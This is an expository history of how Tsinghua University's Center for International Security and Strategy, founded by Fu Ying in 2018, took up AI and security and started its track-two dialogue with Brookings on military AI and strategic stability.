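# How Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy Began Its Work on AI and Security, 2018–2019

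## What was the center, and why did it take up AI?

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a foreign-policy think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, founded it on 7 November 2018 and became its first chair. Its main research subjects from the start included artificial intelligence, along with older topics such as global order and international security. Eleven months after its founding, the center and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, opened talks on the military uses of AI.

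Diplomats call talks like these a track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials of two countries meet regularly and unofficially, without speaking for any government. Official diplomacy is track one. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) uses the term for the Brookings meetings and explains it only as "unofficial". Its co-author John Allen, a retired American general, was president of Brookings at the time.

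Another term, strategic stability, comes from the nuclear age and means a condition in which rival powers, above all nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. If two countries each trust that enough of their missiles would survive a surprise attack, neither gains much by shooting first. A weapon that could find and destroy those missiles, or that a general merely believes could do so, gives both sides a reason to act quickly. Xiao and Zhu (2024), who both belong to the center, write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that it is extremely important to keep military AI from disturbing strategic stability.

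### Fu Ying

Fu joined China's foreign service in 1978 and worked mostly on Asia. Her Tsinghua University biography lists a year in Cambodia as China's first civilian UN peacekeeper, a posting in Indonesia, and then three ambassadorships: the Philippines from 1998, Australia from 2004 and the United Kingdom from 2007. From 2009 to 2013 she was a vice minister of foreign affairs, responsible first for Europe and later for Asia. She then moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the foreign affairs committee and was spokesperson for its annual sessions.

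Accounts differ on the title the center's founder held in 2018. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018), a notice from that summer, calls her chairperson of the committee, but she had held that post in the previous Congress, from 2013 to 2017. The Tsinghua biography correctly lists her as vice-chair in the new Congress, which first met in March 2018. Either way, she still held an office in the Chinese state when she founded the center.

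### AI at Tsinghua before the center

By then the Chinese government had made AI a national project. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a development plan that aimed to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Meanwhile, relations with the United States worsened. American tariffs on $34 billion worth of Chinese goods took effect on 6 July 2018, and China retaliated with its own tariffs the same day.

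Eight days later Tsinghua opened its World Peace Forum, a yearly scholarly conference on international security that has official backing. Yang Jiechi, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo and the head of its central foreign affairs office, addressed the opening ceremony, according to Tsinghua University (2018). AI was a major topic in the discussions that followed. Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, spoke on four Chinese-language panels between 15 and 17 July, at the forum and at an academic conference Tsinghua ran alongside it, and three of the four dealt with AI. On those panels, engineers, political scientists and economists debated the good and bad effects AI would have as it spread, now that it was part of national development plans.

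Fu, a serving parliamentarian and former vice minister, chaired some of these discussions. Saalman took her presence as a sign that they were more than academic, which is a fair reading given Fu's positions. Fu also gave a keynote speech on 15 July, almost four months before she had a research center to study AI, in which she called for cooperation to prevent the threat of AI.

Saalman also learned of China's "Artificial Intelligence Principles". She said their development signaled an effort to move beyond the domestic sphere and shape AI norms worldwide. The EastWest Institute notice does not quote the principles or name anyone who wrote them, so it doesn't show whether they came from a ministry or from a few professors. This matters a good deal to Saalman's conclusion, because a government draft would be evidence of state policy, while a scholars' draft would show that people near the government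 were trying out language for such a policy.

Members of Fu's own legislature, the National People's Congress, also heard warnings about AI. In 2018 its Standing Committee, which does the legislature's work between yearly sessions, heard a lecture on the technology. According to the translation in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, the lecturer described enthusiasts, who expect a fourth industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which regards AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible trigger of a third world war. The lecturer also cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, the American laboratory OpenAI and other institutions had published that February. The lecture was a survey of opinion, and the lawmakers did not necessarily share the devil camp's fears, but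 Western arguments about the dangers of AI had evidently reached senior Chinese politicians before the center opened.

Throughout this period, the Chinese government's public position on AI was friendly to foreigners. In September 2018, while the United States and China were imposing new tariffs on each other, Vice-Premier Liu He told a conference in Shanghai that all countries could share in the benefits of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Artificial intelligence community seeks international collaboration at industry conference* (2018). A Chinese speaker who called for cooperation on AI that year was agreeing with the leadership and took little risk.

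### The founding message

That autumn Tsinghua made Fu an adjunct professor and the honorary dean of its Institute of International Relations. One Tsinghua news list dates the headline about the appointment 31 October 2018, and another dates the same headline 7 November. CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) also gives 7 November as the date the center was founded. The appointment and the new center were connected; Fu begins her founding message with thanks for the appointment and then turns directly to the center.

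The message and Tsinghua's biography of Fu both call the new body the "Center for International Strategy and Security". At some later point it changed its English name to the Center for International Security and Strategy, keeping the initials CISS. The center's first bulletin, *国际战略与安全研究简讯* (2019), uses two versions of the Chinese name, one with the word for "international" and one without.

Most of the message, which is still on CISS's website, is about what a think tank is for. Fu writes that China came late to think tanks and has caught up in numbers but still lags well behind in quality. She draws three tests of a good think tank from her decades of dealing with them as a diplomat. The first is "thirst-quenching", which means that research should be realistic and specific and meet an actual need of the country's foreign policy. The second is "speaking-out". Fu says foreigners are eager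 for information about China, but much of what they get is biased or misleading. She attributes this both to ideological differences and to China's own failure to supply more and better information, and she wants think tanks to help the country shape its image abroad. The third is "serving", which means that although think tanks do not make or carry out decisions, their researchers should put themselves in the place of the people who do.

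The center's two missions follow closely from these tests. The first is to study world order, security and international relations so that it can advise on how China makes and carries out its foreign policy. The second is to explain China's ideas and policies to the outside world through exchanges with foreigners, which made contact with foreign think tanks part of its work from the beginning.

AI comes up once, where Fu hopes that the center's main research interests will be "global order, international security governance, artificial intelligence and national security". The English leaves it unclear whether "national security" is a separate subject or belongs with AI. The Chinese wording on CISS's website in 2020 more clearly lists "AI and security" as a single item. AI was the only technology on the list, and it was included as a security problem.

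Fu also planned for a small core of researchers to work with an expert committee and a joint research team, both of which would include people from outside the university. Few foreign policy specialists can judge what a targeting algorithm can do, so the center needed engineers, lawyers and soldiers from elsewhere. By 2024, Xiao and Zhu could report a stable interdisciplinary team on military AI.

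### Why AI?

The message gives no argument for choosing AI, so the reason has to be inferred from the circumstances. The simplest explanation is that Fu, the founder, brought the subject with her. She had chaired the panels and given the keynote in July, and she wrote the list in November. AI was also an obvious subject by her own first test, that a think tank should supply what the state's foreign policy needs. The State Council had given AI a national plan, and Washington also regarded the technology as decisive. Chinese diplomats would need positions on it and had few people who could write them.

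Rivalry with the United States made the matter urgent. In *世界處於選擇關口* ("The World at a Point of Choice"), an essay published in the newspaper 參考消息 on 28 December 2018, Fu wrote that competition between great powers, above all China and the United States, had again become a main issue in world affairs. She thought that the pull of international cooperation was weakening and that the two countries' next decisions would affect the course of the century.

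A few days earlier, the center had held one of its first large meetings, on relations between China and the United States. More than forty Chinese scholars and business people met outside Beijing on 22 and 23 December. According to the center's bulletin, participants thought the United States was concentrating on advanced technology, key industries and skilled people to cut China off from its sources of know-how. They spoke of American steps towards "decoupling", the separation of the two economies, but considered a complete breakdown of relations very unlikely because American companies had too much at stake in China. At a second conference, in January 2019, participants discussed new technology as possibly the main direction of future competition between the two countries. The bulletin doesn't attach names to these opinions or present them as the center's own. They do show that AI first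 came up at the center alongside trade, export restrictions and the fear of war, and only later became the subject of separate publications.

### Party, state and access

In her message, Fu is frank about the limits on such a center's independence. She writes that think tanks on international affairs are "mainly policy-serving institutes" and can judge and advise well only if they keep to "the political direction of serving the Party, the country and the people". CISS still describes itself as serving China's foreign policy and national security.

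One of the center's two missions is to present China's positions to foreigners, which limits what its publications can prove. A paper that blames Washington for an arms race, or describes Chinese policy as restrained, may be right, but it is weak evidence for its own claim. Anyone who wants to know what the Chinese armed forces were building needs other sources. The center's silence about a program is even weaker evidence, because it has every reason to avoid discussing Chinese programs that are awkward for Beijing. Fu's much later essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, fits this pattern. It credits China with a responsible approach to governing AI, accuses American policy of narrow self-interest, and criticizes no Chinese policy.

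In June 2018, a month before the panels on the dangers of AI, a vice president of Tsinghua published an article pledging the university's support for military-civil fusion, the national policy of sharing technology and talent between civilian institutions and the armed forces. *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, is a translation of that article. The article does not concern the center, which did not yet exist, and large American universities also do military research. Still, calls for restraint and work on military AI both came from the Tsinghua campus that summer.

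The papers are still useful as a narrower record of what a well-connected Chinese institution was willing to say in public about AI and war, and when. An argument about how a weapon might misread a crisis can also be checked on its merits, whoever pays the person making it.

This closeness to government is useful in unofficial talks. Americans achieve little by explaining their worries about autonomous weapons to Chinese professors who can't pass them on to officials. According to the CISS bulletin, participants at the center's first two conferences included a serving director from the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, a former deputy commander of the air force, and Yao Yunzhu, a specialist on US–China defense relations from the Academy of Military Sciences. Xiao and Zhu write that in the Brookings project, the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary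 reports to government departments. Proposals could reach officials this way, and objections could come back, without either government having to take responsibility for them.

Under this arrangement, foreign participants can rarely tell whether a Chinese colleague is offering a personal view or an approved position. Officials who receive reports on the talks may also not act on them. Xiao and Zhu, who have good reason to promote such talks, name no decision in Beijing or Washington that the reports changed.

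## How did the center describe the dangers of AI?

Fu wrote the center's first research report, published in 2019, on how AI affects relations between states. In April of that year, the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics* published her article on the same subject. CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), the English web page for the report, summarizes its argument that AI affects the international order through the "international configuration" and norms. "Configuration" is a common translation of *geju*, a word Chinese foreign-policy writers use for the distribution of strength among the major powers. Norms are the rules those powers expect each other to follow.

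The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) quotes Fu's view that the discussion can only cover AI "that we know of", meaning existing technology that runs on computing power, algorithms and data. Specialists call this weak or narrow AI. It can recognize speech or translate a text but can't switch to a different kind of problem. Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would think and plan at about the level of a person, and a superintelligence would far outdo the best human minds. A later paper in the center's series, *Uncertainties* (2020), also notes that scientists generally placed AI at the weak stage.

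This limit was sensible for a former diplomat, since governments can hardly negotiate over a machine that nobody has built. But treating AI only as a tool also led the center to look for danger mostly in what states do with it, and to leave out the possibility that people might lose control of a much more capable system.

### Power among states

Fu argued that a country's lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. That would give the leading country a strong reason to withhold its technology, and its rival a strong reason to catch up quickly. But Fu also thought it was very uncertain how much AI would affect military affairs, and in what way. She complained that strategists still tended to look at the subject from a single angle. Without a fuller understanding, their countermeasures could become "a new Maginot line", a reference to the costly French fortifications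 that the German army went around in 1940.

Anyone who is unsure how AI will change war can't also be sure that the leader in AI will win. But the two claims make sense together as an explanation of why governments spend early, because a government that waits for proof may learn too late that it needed the technology.

AI could also shift power through the economy. In the undated essay *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, Feng, a Chinese scholar outside the center, describes how this would happen. Machines replace workers, so the gains go to the owners of capital and data and much less to wages. Capital and skilled people then move to the countries that already lead, which leaves developing countries less time to modernize. Inside the leading countries, big technology companies take over some of the state's influence on finance and information, and a small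 community of top scientists gains influence of its own. In time, both groups become actors in world politics alongside states. Feng gives no figures and treats lasting mass unemployment as a certainty, so this account is better read as a possible path than as a forecast.

### Six principles

The center proposed six principles for norms between states: well-being, security, sharing, peace, rule of law and cooperation. According to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, the center admitted that these were still vague and abstract, and wanted to work on them with foreign experts to find what all sides could accept. The principle of peace, for example, gave military planners no way to decide which weapons to cancel.

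By mid-2019 governments, companies and research bodies had issued more than forty sets of AI ethics guidelines. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that none of them covered more than 65 percent of the others. In June a committee under China's science ministry added eight principles of its own. The committee's list shares several items with the center's, including security, sharing and cooperation, but it also includes privacy and "agile governance" and leaves out peace and the rule of law. These differences make sense because the ministry was guiding companies and research projects at home, while the center was writing about relations between countries.

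The second paper in the series, CISS's *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth* (2020), reported a survey and had little to do with states. The survey used two versions of a questionnaire, the longer of which added a question asking for a one-sentence comment on the future of AI. CISS called the paper a "pre-research report", or pilot, which is better for finding out which questions to ask than for measuring opinion. The survey was worth attempting because public survey data on how Chinese people see AI is scarce, but the center's arguments about war did not depend on it.

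### Beside Kissinger and Schmidt

On 21 November 2019, a month after the first meeting with Brookings, Fu spoke on a panel at the New Economy Forum outside Beijing. The other speakers were Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In her notes, which CISS published in both languages as *Fu Ying’s Remarks on Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2020), she began by saying that superintelligence was still far off, but that AI had already passed humans at some specific tasks and their number was growing fast.

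Kissinger feared that AI might change human consciousness and end the age of reason that began with the Enlightenment. Fu called this a powerful argument. She said that before China and the United States could discuss the technology, they had to decide whether to face it together or as enemies. The Americans and the Soviets had gone through many crises, some of which threatened humanity's survival, before they agreed on any restraint. Fu asked whether the world would need an even bigger crisis this time.

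She spent much of the rest arguing against "decoupling". She said American companies led in technology, especially semiconductors, while China had the largest market of users, which helped developers improve algorithms faster. She cited a count of about 4,000 AI papers that Chinese and American researchers had written together between 2013 and 2017. She warned that if Washington forced a break, China would find other partners or develop its own solutions, and American companies would lose influence.

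Fu also thought that American fear came partly from misreading the 2017 development plan. She said China wanted to become one of the world's centers of AI innovation, not the only one. Her reading is possible because the Chinese phrase has no article or plural, and English versions that have China aiming to be "the" leading center are more specific than the original. But in the Chinese text of her remarks, the same sentence of the plan also calls for Chinese AI as a whole to reach a "world-leading level" by 2030. *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), the edited version for foreign readers, includes the more modest goal and omits the other. An American official who read the whole sentence could still reasonably worry.

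### Third parties and machines that act alone

The website China-US Focus published that edited version on 17 December 2019, the same day as a gloomier essay by An Gang, an adjunct fellow at the center. In *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn’t*, An (2019) judged cooperation on developing AI "virtually impossible" for the time being and wrote that the urgent task was to control the risks of a rivalry that would last for decades.

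An's main security worry was that AI is fairly easy to acquire. Middle powers, some of them facing stronger neighbors, were already trying to use it militarily. As the technology spread, they would try to adopt it early to offset an opponent's strength. The great powers would have to spend more in response, and everyone's behavior would become harder to predict. Terrorist groups might get hold of it too.

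The barrier to military AI is lower for some uses than for others. A small army can buy a drone and fit it with software that recognizes vehicles, but it can't so easily build a network that directs a whole campaign. An attributes the Chinese and American lead to advantages few countries have, such as huge amounts of data and strong basic research, which suggests that a country may need fewer resources to use AI than to lead in it.

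An then turned to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In An's account, the good sense of the great powers and of warship commanders ended it. The mention of commanders probably refers to an incident on a Soviet submarine, where, by several accounts, the officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo. An asked who would come to the rescue if a third party caused a disaster with new technology, or if an AI system set off a crisis by its own decision.

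Both cases are plausible, but An leaves out the intermediate steps. A third party's attack would endanger relations between Beijing and Washington mainly if one blamed the other or an ally pulled them in. An AI system could start a crisis only if someone had already given it control over something dangerous. Governments could intervene at these points, for example by agreeing on how to consult each other after an unexplained attack.

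An's argument about separation also has a gap. An wrote that if the two countries cut each other off, progress would slow down, which would increase the risk of humans losing control. It isn't obvious why slower progress would increase that risk, since it could just as well give people more time to make rules. Perhaps An meant that two closed programs would share no safety standards.

### Would AI make war more likely?

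Fu's remarks and An's essay describe only one path to instability in any detail, the spread of AI to weaker actors. Neither explains how AI would upset strategic stability between nuclear powers. Fu compares the present with the Cold War and asks for restraint before a crisis rather than after it. An discusses the end of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the American wish to bring China into nuclear talks, then treats AI as a separate, "emerging" field of competition.

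Other Chinese authors were more specific. Feng argues that AI lowers the threshold for war because it weakens two restraints on governments. Once developers have trained the software for an unmanned weapon, they can copy it to every other weapon of the same type, so replacements need no new training and losses matter less. Fewer soldiers also die, so leaders face less pressure at home. Large countries would therefore restrain themselves less. This argument is convincing for a strong country that attacks a weak one, but less so for China and the United States, since either could strike back at the other's cities and bases, however few soldiers took part in the first exchange.

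The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association concentrated on speed. It cited a simulated air battle in 2016 in which Alpha, a program from the University of Cincinnati, beat a human pilot who had the better aircraft. It said that in the future people might be too slow to take part in fighting in cyberspace or against hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, and that war would enter an age of "flash wars" between machines. According to the association, existing systems could already find and strike targets without a person, but armies usually kept that mode as a last resort, and humans still made the final decisions. Alpha's win shows that software can react quickly, but it doesn't show that a government would let software decide whether to fight.

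Fu and Feng partly contradict each other on misperception. Fu worried that Americans misread Chinese documents, a problem of translation and trust that would exist without AI. Feng expected AI to make leaders' judgments more accurate because it doesn't get tired or act on impulse. But Feng also described deep learning as a black box whose designers don't know what patterns it has found. A leader who gets a warning of attack from such a system can't check its reasoning, and may not have time in a crisis to verify the warning another way.

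Arms-control specialists went further than the center in linking AI to nuclear forces. Cai (2019) devoted a whole essay to the link, *The Shaping of Strategic Stability by Artificial Intelligence*, and concluded that any framework for keeping stability would have to include AI. The essay appeared in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute volume on AI and nuclear risk, edited by Lora Saalman, who spoke on the Tsinghua panels of 2018.

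The usual worry is that software that searches satellite images and other sensor data could make it easier to find missiles hidden on trucks or in submarines. A government that feared this might scatter its missiles early in a crisis or prepare to launch them on the first warning, and a false alarm would then be far more dangerous. The problem was more serious for China than for the United States because China's arsenal was much smaller, so each lost weapon would matter more.

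CISS researchers later treated the matter as an open debate. In *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the arguments about military AI and stability, along with three proposed remedies: lessons from older arms control, a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and rules for how the technology develops. They expected none to prevail soon.

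### Warning of a race while running in it

The Center for a New American Security published Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* in February 2019. Allen, an American analyst (not the John Allen of Brookings), objected that Chinese officials and scholars warned of an AI arms race while China was building military AI and supporting only a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Fu had in effect given the same warning in July 2018, when she called for cooperation.

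At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It defined these weapons narrowly, so that a weapon could count only if it was impossible to stop once started. Few generals want a weapon they can't stop, so a country could accept the ban and still build almost any weapon that uses AI for tasks such as finding, choosing or engaging targets, with or without a human decision.

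Allen added that none of this proves the warnings are insincere. A government can honestly fear a race and still take part because stopping alone would leave it weaker, and American officials could say the same of their own programs.

The objection does affect how to read the Chinese texts of that year. The armed robots and automatic defenses in the paper by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association are American, Israeli, Russian and French. The association asked serious questions about them, such as whether AI weapons are subject to the law of war, including its rules of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain), but it asked none of these questions about a Chinese weapon. An was more candid, at least in general terms, and wrote that no country can resist the temptations of a technological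 revolution. An also noted that "technological patriotism" was strong in China, in the spirit of the state campaign that had produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

### How the language changed

By 2025 Fu no longer discussed only existing AI. CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports on a session in Paris that February where she appeared with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. According to China-US Focus, she said that China was closely following international discussions of the risks of AGI, and that Chinese scientists and their foreign colleagues broadly agreed about safety.

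Fu and Bengio also discussed open-source models, which anyone can download. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* recounts Bengio's view that bad actors could misuse these models, but that openness also makes problems easier to find. The article treats the secrecy of some large companies as the greater worry. This position was convenient for a Chinese speaker, since leading Chinese developers were releasing their models openly and most of their American rivals were not.

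*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the new China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, the most advanced models. In 2026 the center's deputy director, Xiao Qian, recorded a podcast at the World Peace Forum on how to build strategic stability in the age of AI. CISS introduced the podcast by noting that China and the United States were resuming government talks on AI.

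## How did the center come to work with Americans?

Americans were talking to Chinese specialists about military AI before CISS existed. Gregory Allen, whose February 2019 report objected to Chinese warnings of an arms race, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He attended diplomatic, military and business conferences and met foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research, think tank scholars and company executives. The World Peace Forum in July 2018 also included a private roundtable on AI.

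These contacts depended on conference invitations. An American visitor might hear a Chinese officer's opinion over dinner and never get to ask a follow-up question. In a standing dialogue, the same people would meet several times, so they could take a question home and answer it at a later meeting.

### The forum of July 2019

On 9 July 2019 the center held its own session, "Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Governance", at the World Peace Forum. According to CISS, the purpose was to discuss AI's effect on humanity, future development, risks and governance. Fu moderated. Sixteen people took part in two panel discussions, and students presented the center's youth survey.

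The American speakers came from different fields. Gregory Allen and Paul Scharre had both worked on military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Tom Stefanick was a visiting researcher at Brookings, and Rand Waltzman was deputy chief technology officer of the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the American armed forces. Wendell Wallach studied the ethics of technology at Yale, and John Havens ran an ethics program at the IEEE, an international association of engineers. Allen was invited even though he had published his criticism of China's position only five months earlier.

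Fu argued that the world urgently needed norms for AI, because every major technology brings risks and this one could affect the future of humanity. She said China was "leading the world in this field" and pointed to two recent documents, the Beijing AI Principles and the eight principles from the science ministry's committee. But she argued that one country's principles could not contain risks that cross borders, so governments and experts had to work out international rules through dialogue. Her claim about China's leadership was somewhat overstated, since many such lists already existed, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it. Her argument for international rules is strongest for weapons, because one army's mistake can start a war with another.

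The speakers differed on where international rules should come from. Havens wanted experts and practitioners from many countries and cultures to write technical standards together. Luan Qun, from a research institute for China's information industry, noted that the United States, Europe and Japan all had their own AI strategies and thought China should begin from principles in Chinese culture. Zeng Yi, who had helped draft the ministry committee's list, wanted China to share its philosophy with the world. These positions are compatible if Chinese ideas are one contribution among several, but much harder to combine if each power starts from its own tradition and expects the others to adopt the result.

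Zhang Bo, the director of Tsinghua's AI institute, distinguished the dangers of immature technology from the dangers of working technology that people misuse. A program that mistakes a bus for a tank needs more testing, but an aggressor can still use one that identifies tanks perfectly. Gregory Allen spoke mainly about immature technology. He said that electricity caused many accidents and fires at first, and became safe because people put great effort into making it so. The comparison works less well in war, where an enemy is trying to make the system fail. Waltzman came close to this objection when he said that, after three decades in AI, he thought stopping hackers was the biggest problem and that people seldom discussed it.

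### The dispute over military AI

Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said at the session that AI could steady relations between nuclear powers by improving early warning, defense, reconnaissance and simulation. A government that trusts its warning system has less reason to fear a surprise attack or to act on a false alarm. But machine learning and autonomy could also improve missiles and non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. That would encourage arms races and increase the imbalance between strong and weak countries. Saalman gave several talks in Chinese on AI and nuclear deterrence that week. According to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Talks AI and Nuclear Risk in Beijing*, they drew on research and workshops in Europe, East Asia, South Asia and the United States.

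Stefanick doubted that AI would change most military systems in the foreseeable future. He also thought it would not open a huge gap in military strength as long as countries kept cooperating on basic research and algorithms. This is partly right, because any army can use a published algorithm, but armies also need data, chips and years of practice. The cooperation was also in doubt after Washington put the Chinese company Huawei on its export blacklist that May.

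Saalman and Stefanick could both have been right. Most ships, tanks and aircraft might change little while a few systems for finding missiles or warning of an attack improved a lot, and nuclear stability depends heavily on those systems.

Scharre argued that people should keep control of AI in military decisions because the human brain is still the most advanced cognitive system. As reported, this argument could weaken as machines improve. An argument from responsibility would last longer, because a court can try a commander, but not a program, for an unlawful attack.

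The clearest disagreement with Fu came from Sun Maosong, the executive deputy director of the same AI institute at her university. Sun said AI was far from omnipotent. AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, could win only at a single task within fixed limits. Diplomats rarely used machine translation, though tourists did. Sun thought discussion was useful but warned against making policies and norms ahead of time.

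This is sensible for civilian software, since an early rule may ban something harmless or miss the real problem, but it is less convincing for weapons. War is full of situations that nobody trained the software for, so if a system works only within fixed limits, that is a reason to restrict it early. In Fu and Allen, John Allen of Brookings later gave another reason for acting early. He pointed out that serious debate on cybersecurity began only after countries had built and exploited the networks. Once armed forces have paid for AI systems and planned around them, he argued, they will be less willing to give them up.

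### Who approached whom?

At an online event in January 2025, Xiao Qian of CISS gave the most specific account of how the dialogue began. Xiao recalled that Brookings approached Fu after the July session and asked whether the two sides could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The machine-generated transcript, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), garbles Fu's name, but the person it describes, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the center, can only be Fu.

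Other participants dated the project's start earlier. Chris Meserole, whom the moderator introduced as one of the people at Brookings who had driven the project, said it began in "2018 or so". Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, traced them to a conversation in the second half of the 2010s with "a very senior leader in town", whom he did not name. Xiao and Zhu wrote in 2024 that Fu and John Allen had initiated the project.

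These versions are consistent if the idea had been around at Brookings for some time and the July session gave someone a chance to raise it with Fu. That would also help explain how the two institutions could assemble teams and hold a first meeting on such a sensitive subject by October. Xiao's account of the approach deserves the most weight, because Xiao was involved from the start and Meserole, who spoke again later in the event, did not dispute it. But Xiao was recalling it more than five years later. Nobody at the event gave an exact date or named the person at Brookings who asked.

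Stefanick is an obvious candidate because he is the only Brookings researcher CISS named among the July speakers. His presence three months before the first round is suggestive, but it proves only that someone from Brookings attended.

Fu and John Allen may not have needed an intermediary. Both took part in the US–China Leaders Forum in Beijing from 11 to 13 May 2018. Brookings held the forum with the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands, a Californian foundation that hosts high-level retreats, and Tsinghua was the local sponsor. According to Sunnylands, the subjects included AI and regional and global security, and two days of the forum were private. Other participants included Tsinghua's president and Yao Yunzhu, who later attended the center's first conferences. Brookings and Tsinghua had also run a joint policy research center in Beijing since 2006.

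Brookings had also taken a public interest in the subject. Its *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* notes how often people described the competition as an "arms race". On 12 March 2019 its scholars held a panel in Washington, which its *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence* describes as a discussion of rivalry and of ways to reduce the technology's risks together. Ryan Hass, a China specialist who later joined the dialogue, spoke there. Zhao (2019) reported in *Cooperation on AI urged by US expert* that Hass said people who saw AI only as an accelerant of rivalry would be "missing the big picture".

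None of these accounts mentions another American institution that the center considered or turned down, though there were alternatives. People from CNAS and RAND had attended the July session, and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held a roundtable on AI in Paris on 16 and 17 September. *Tech Cooperation at a Precarious Junction* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2020) describes that meeting as part of a project with a Rockefeller Foundation grant to evaluate China's role in the world. Brookings had long-standing ties to Tsinghua, and its president was a retired four-star general, a good match in rank for a former vice minister. These are plausible reasons for choosing Brookings, but neither partner has said they were its reasons.

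### The funders

The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, a private think tank in Los Angeles, paid for the dialogue. Minderoo was involved from the beginning. Xiao thanked it for supporting the first round, and its *Genie in a bottle* dates Forrest's part in the talks to 2019. Xiao also mentioned a foundation's support for the July session, but the transcript has only "our foundation", which could mean Minderoo or another donor.

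It is harder to tell when Berggruen became involved. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020), the center's news item on the second round, names no funder, but this is little evidence either way because the participants had agreed to keep the discussions confidential until December 2020. That month, Fu and John Allen listed Berggruen and Minderoo among the four organizers of a series that began in October 2019, and CISS (2020) described both as supporters of the project. This suggests, but does not prove, that Berggruen was involved from the first round.

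Berggruen's co-founder Nathan Gardels explained its reasons in an essay, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He expected conflict to continue because China was determined never to fall behind the West in technology again and the two sides disagreed deeply about values. But he thought neither could want a war started by machines outside human control, and he was especially worried about AI in the command of nuclear weapons. He called the practical answer "a partnership of rivals".

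Forrest made his fortune in iron ore, most of which goes to China, so he has a commercial as well as a humanitarian interest in peace between China and the United States. In 2025 he described an unrestrained AI arms race as far more dangerous than the nuclear one. He summed up his aim as "no harm to citizens". He also hoped that military AI might spare civilians and directly endanger the leaders who order wars, making them less willing to fight.

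This hope conflicts with strategic stability, because a leader who expects a sudden, precise attack on himself may strike first. The dialogue's Chinese and American organizers mostly spoke of restraint and human control, which Forrest also supported, and did not adopt his hope as their aim.

### What each side stood to gain

John Allen wrote in 2020 that there had been a "marked absence" of sustained talks between the two governments on AI and national security, while direct communication was breaking down on other issues too. He thought this was worsening a security dilemma, in which each country arms because it fears the other, and its preparations then confirm the other's fears. Both teams agreed from the outset that the main value of meeting would be to learn how the other side makes decisions about AI-enabled weapons, with finding common norms second.

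The Americans probably had more to learn than the Chinese. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the dialogue, said in 2025 that the United States had published and openly discussed its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from China. Without such statements to read, American experts needed someone to explain how Chinese institutions thought about military AI.

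The talks served both of the center's founding missions, advising on policy and explaining China abroad. They also gave Fu's campaign against decoupling a working example of cooperation in a field where Washington was particularly suspicious of China. Xiao said that when governments were not ready to discuss the subject directly, scholars could do the research beforehand.

Both countries also had a reason to show that they took safety seriously. Meserole explained that each side is tempted to cut corners and rush its weapons into service if it believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail or is neglecting safeguards. That temptation may ease somewhat if each learns that the other shares its worries. It won't disappear, because a general can accept that the other side understands the risks and still expect it to gamble.

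Brookings wanted to begin with two countries because, in Meserole's account, useful nuclear norms had started between the superpowers and then spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits this pattern fairly well because the Americans and the Soviets submitted identical drafts in 1967. AI is a harder case because, as another American participant, R. David Edelman, pointed out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), private companies largely invented it and no state has a monopoly on it. An agreement between Beijing and Washington could restrain the two strongest military users, but it would leave out the middle powers and armed groups that An Gang worried about.

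## What did the first round with Brookings begin?

The one-day first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen led the two sides, whose members split into groups to work on separate issues. The teams continued their research over the winter and exchanged results before the second round, which took place in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the city's yearly security conference. Some of the Chinese scholars joined by video. The third round was entirely online because of the pandemic. CISS (2020) dates it to 26 and 27 October 2020, though CISS later gave the date as 31 October.

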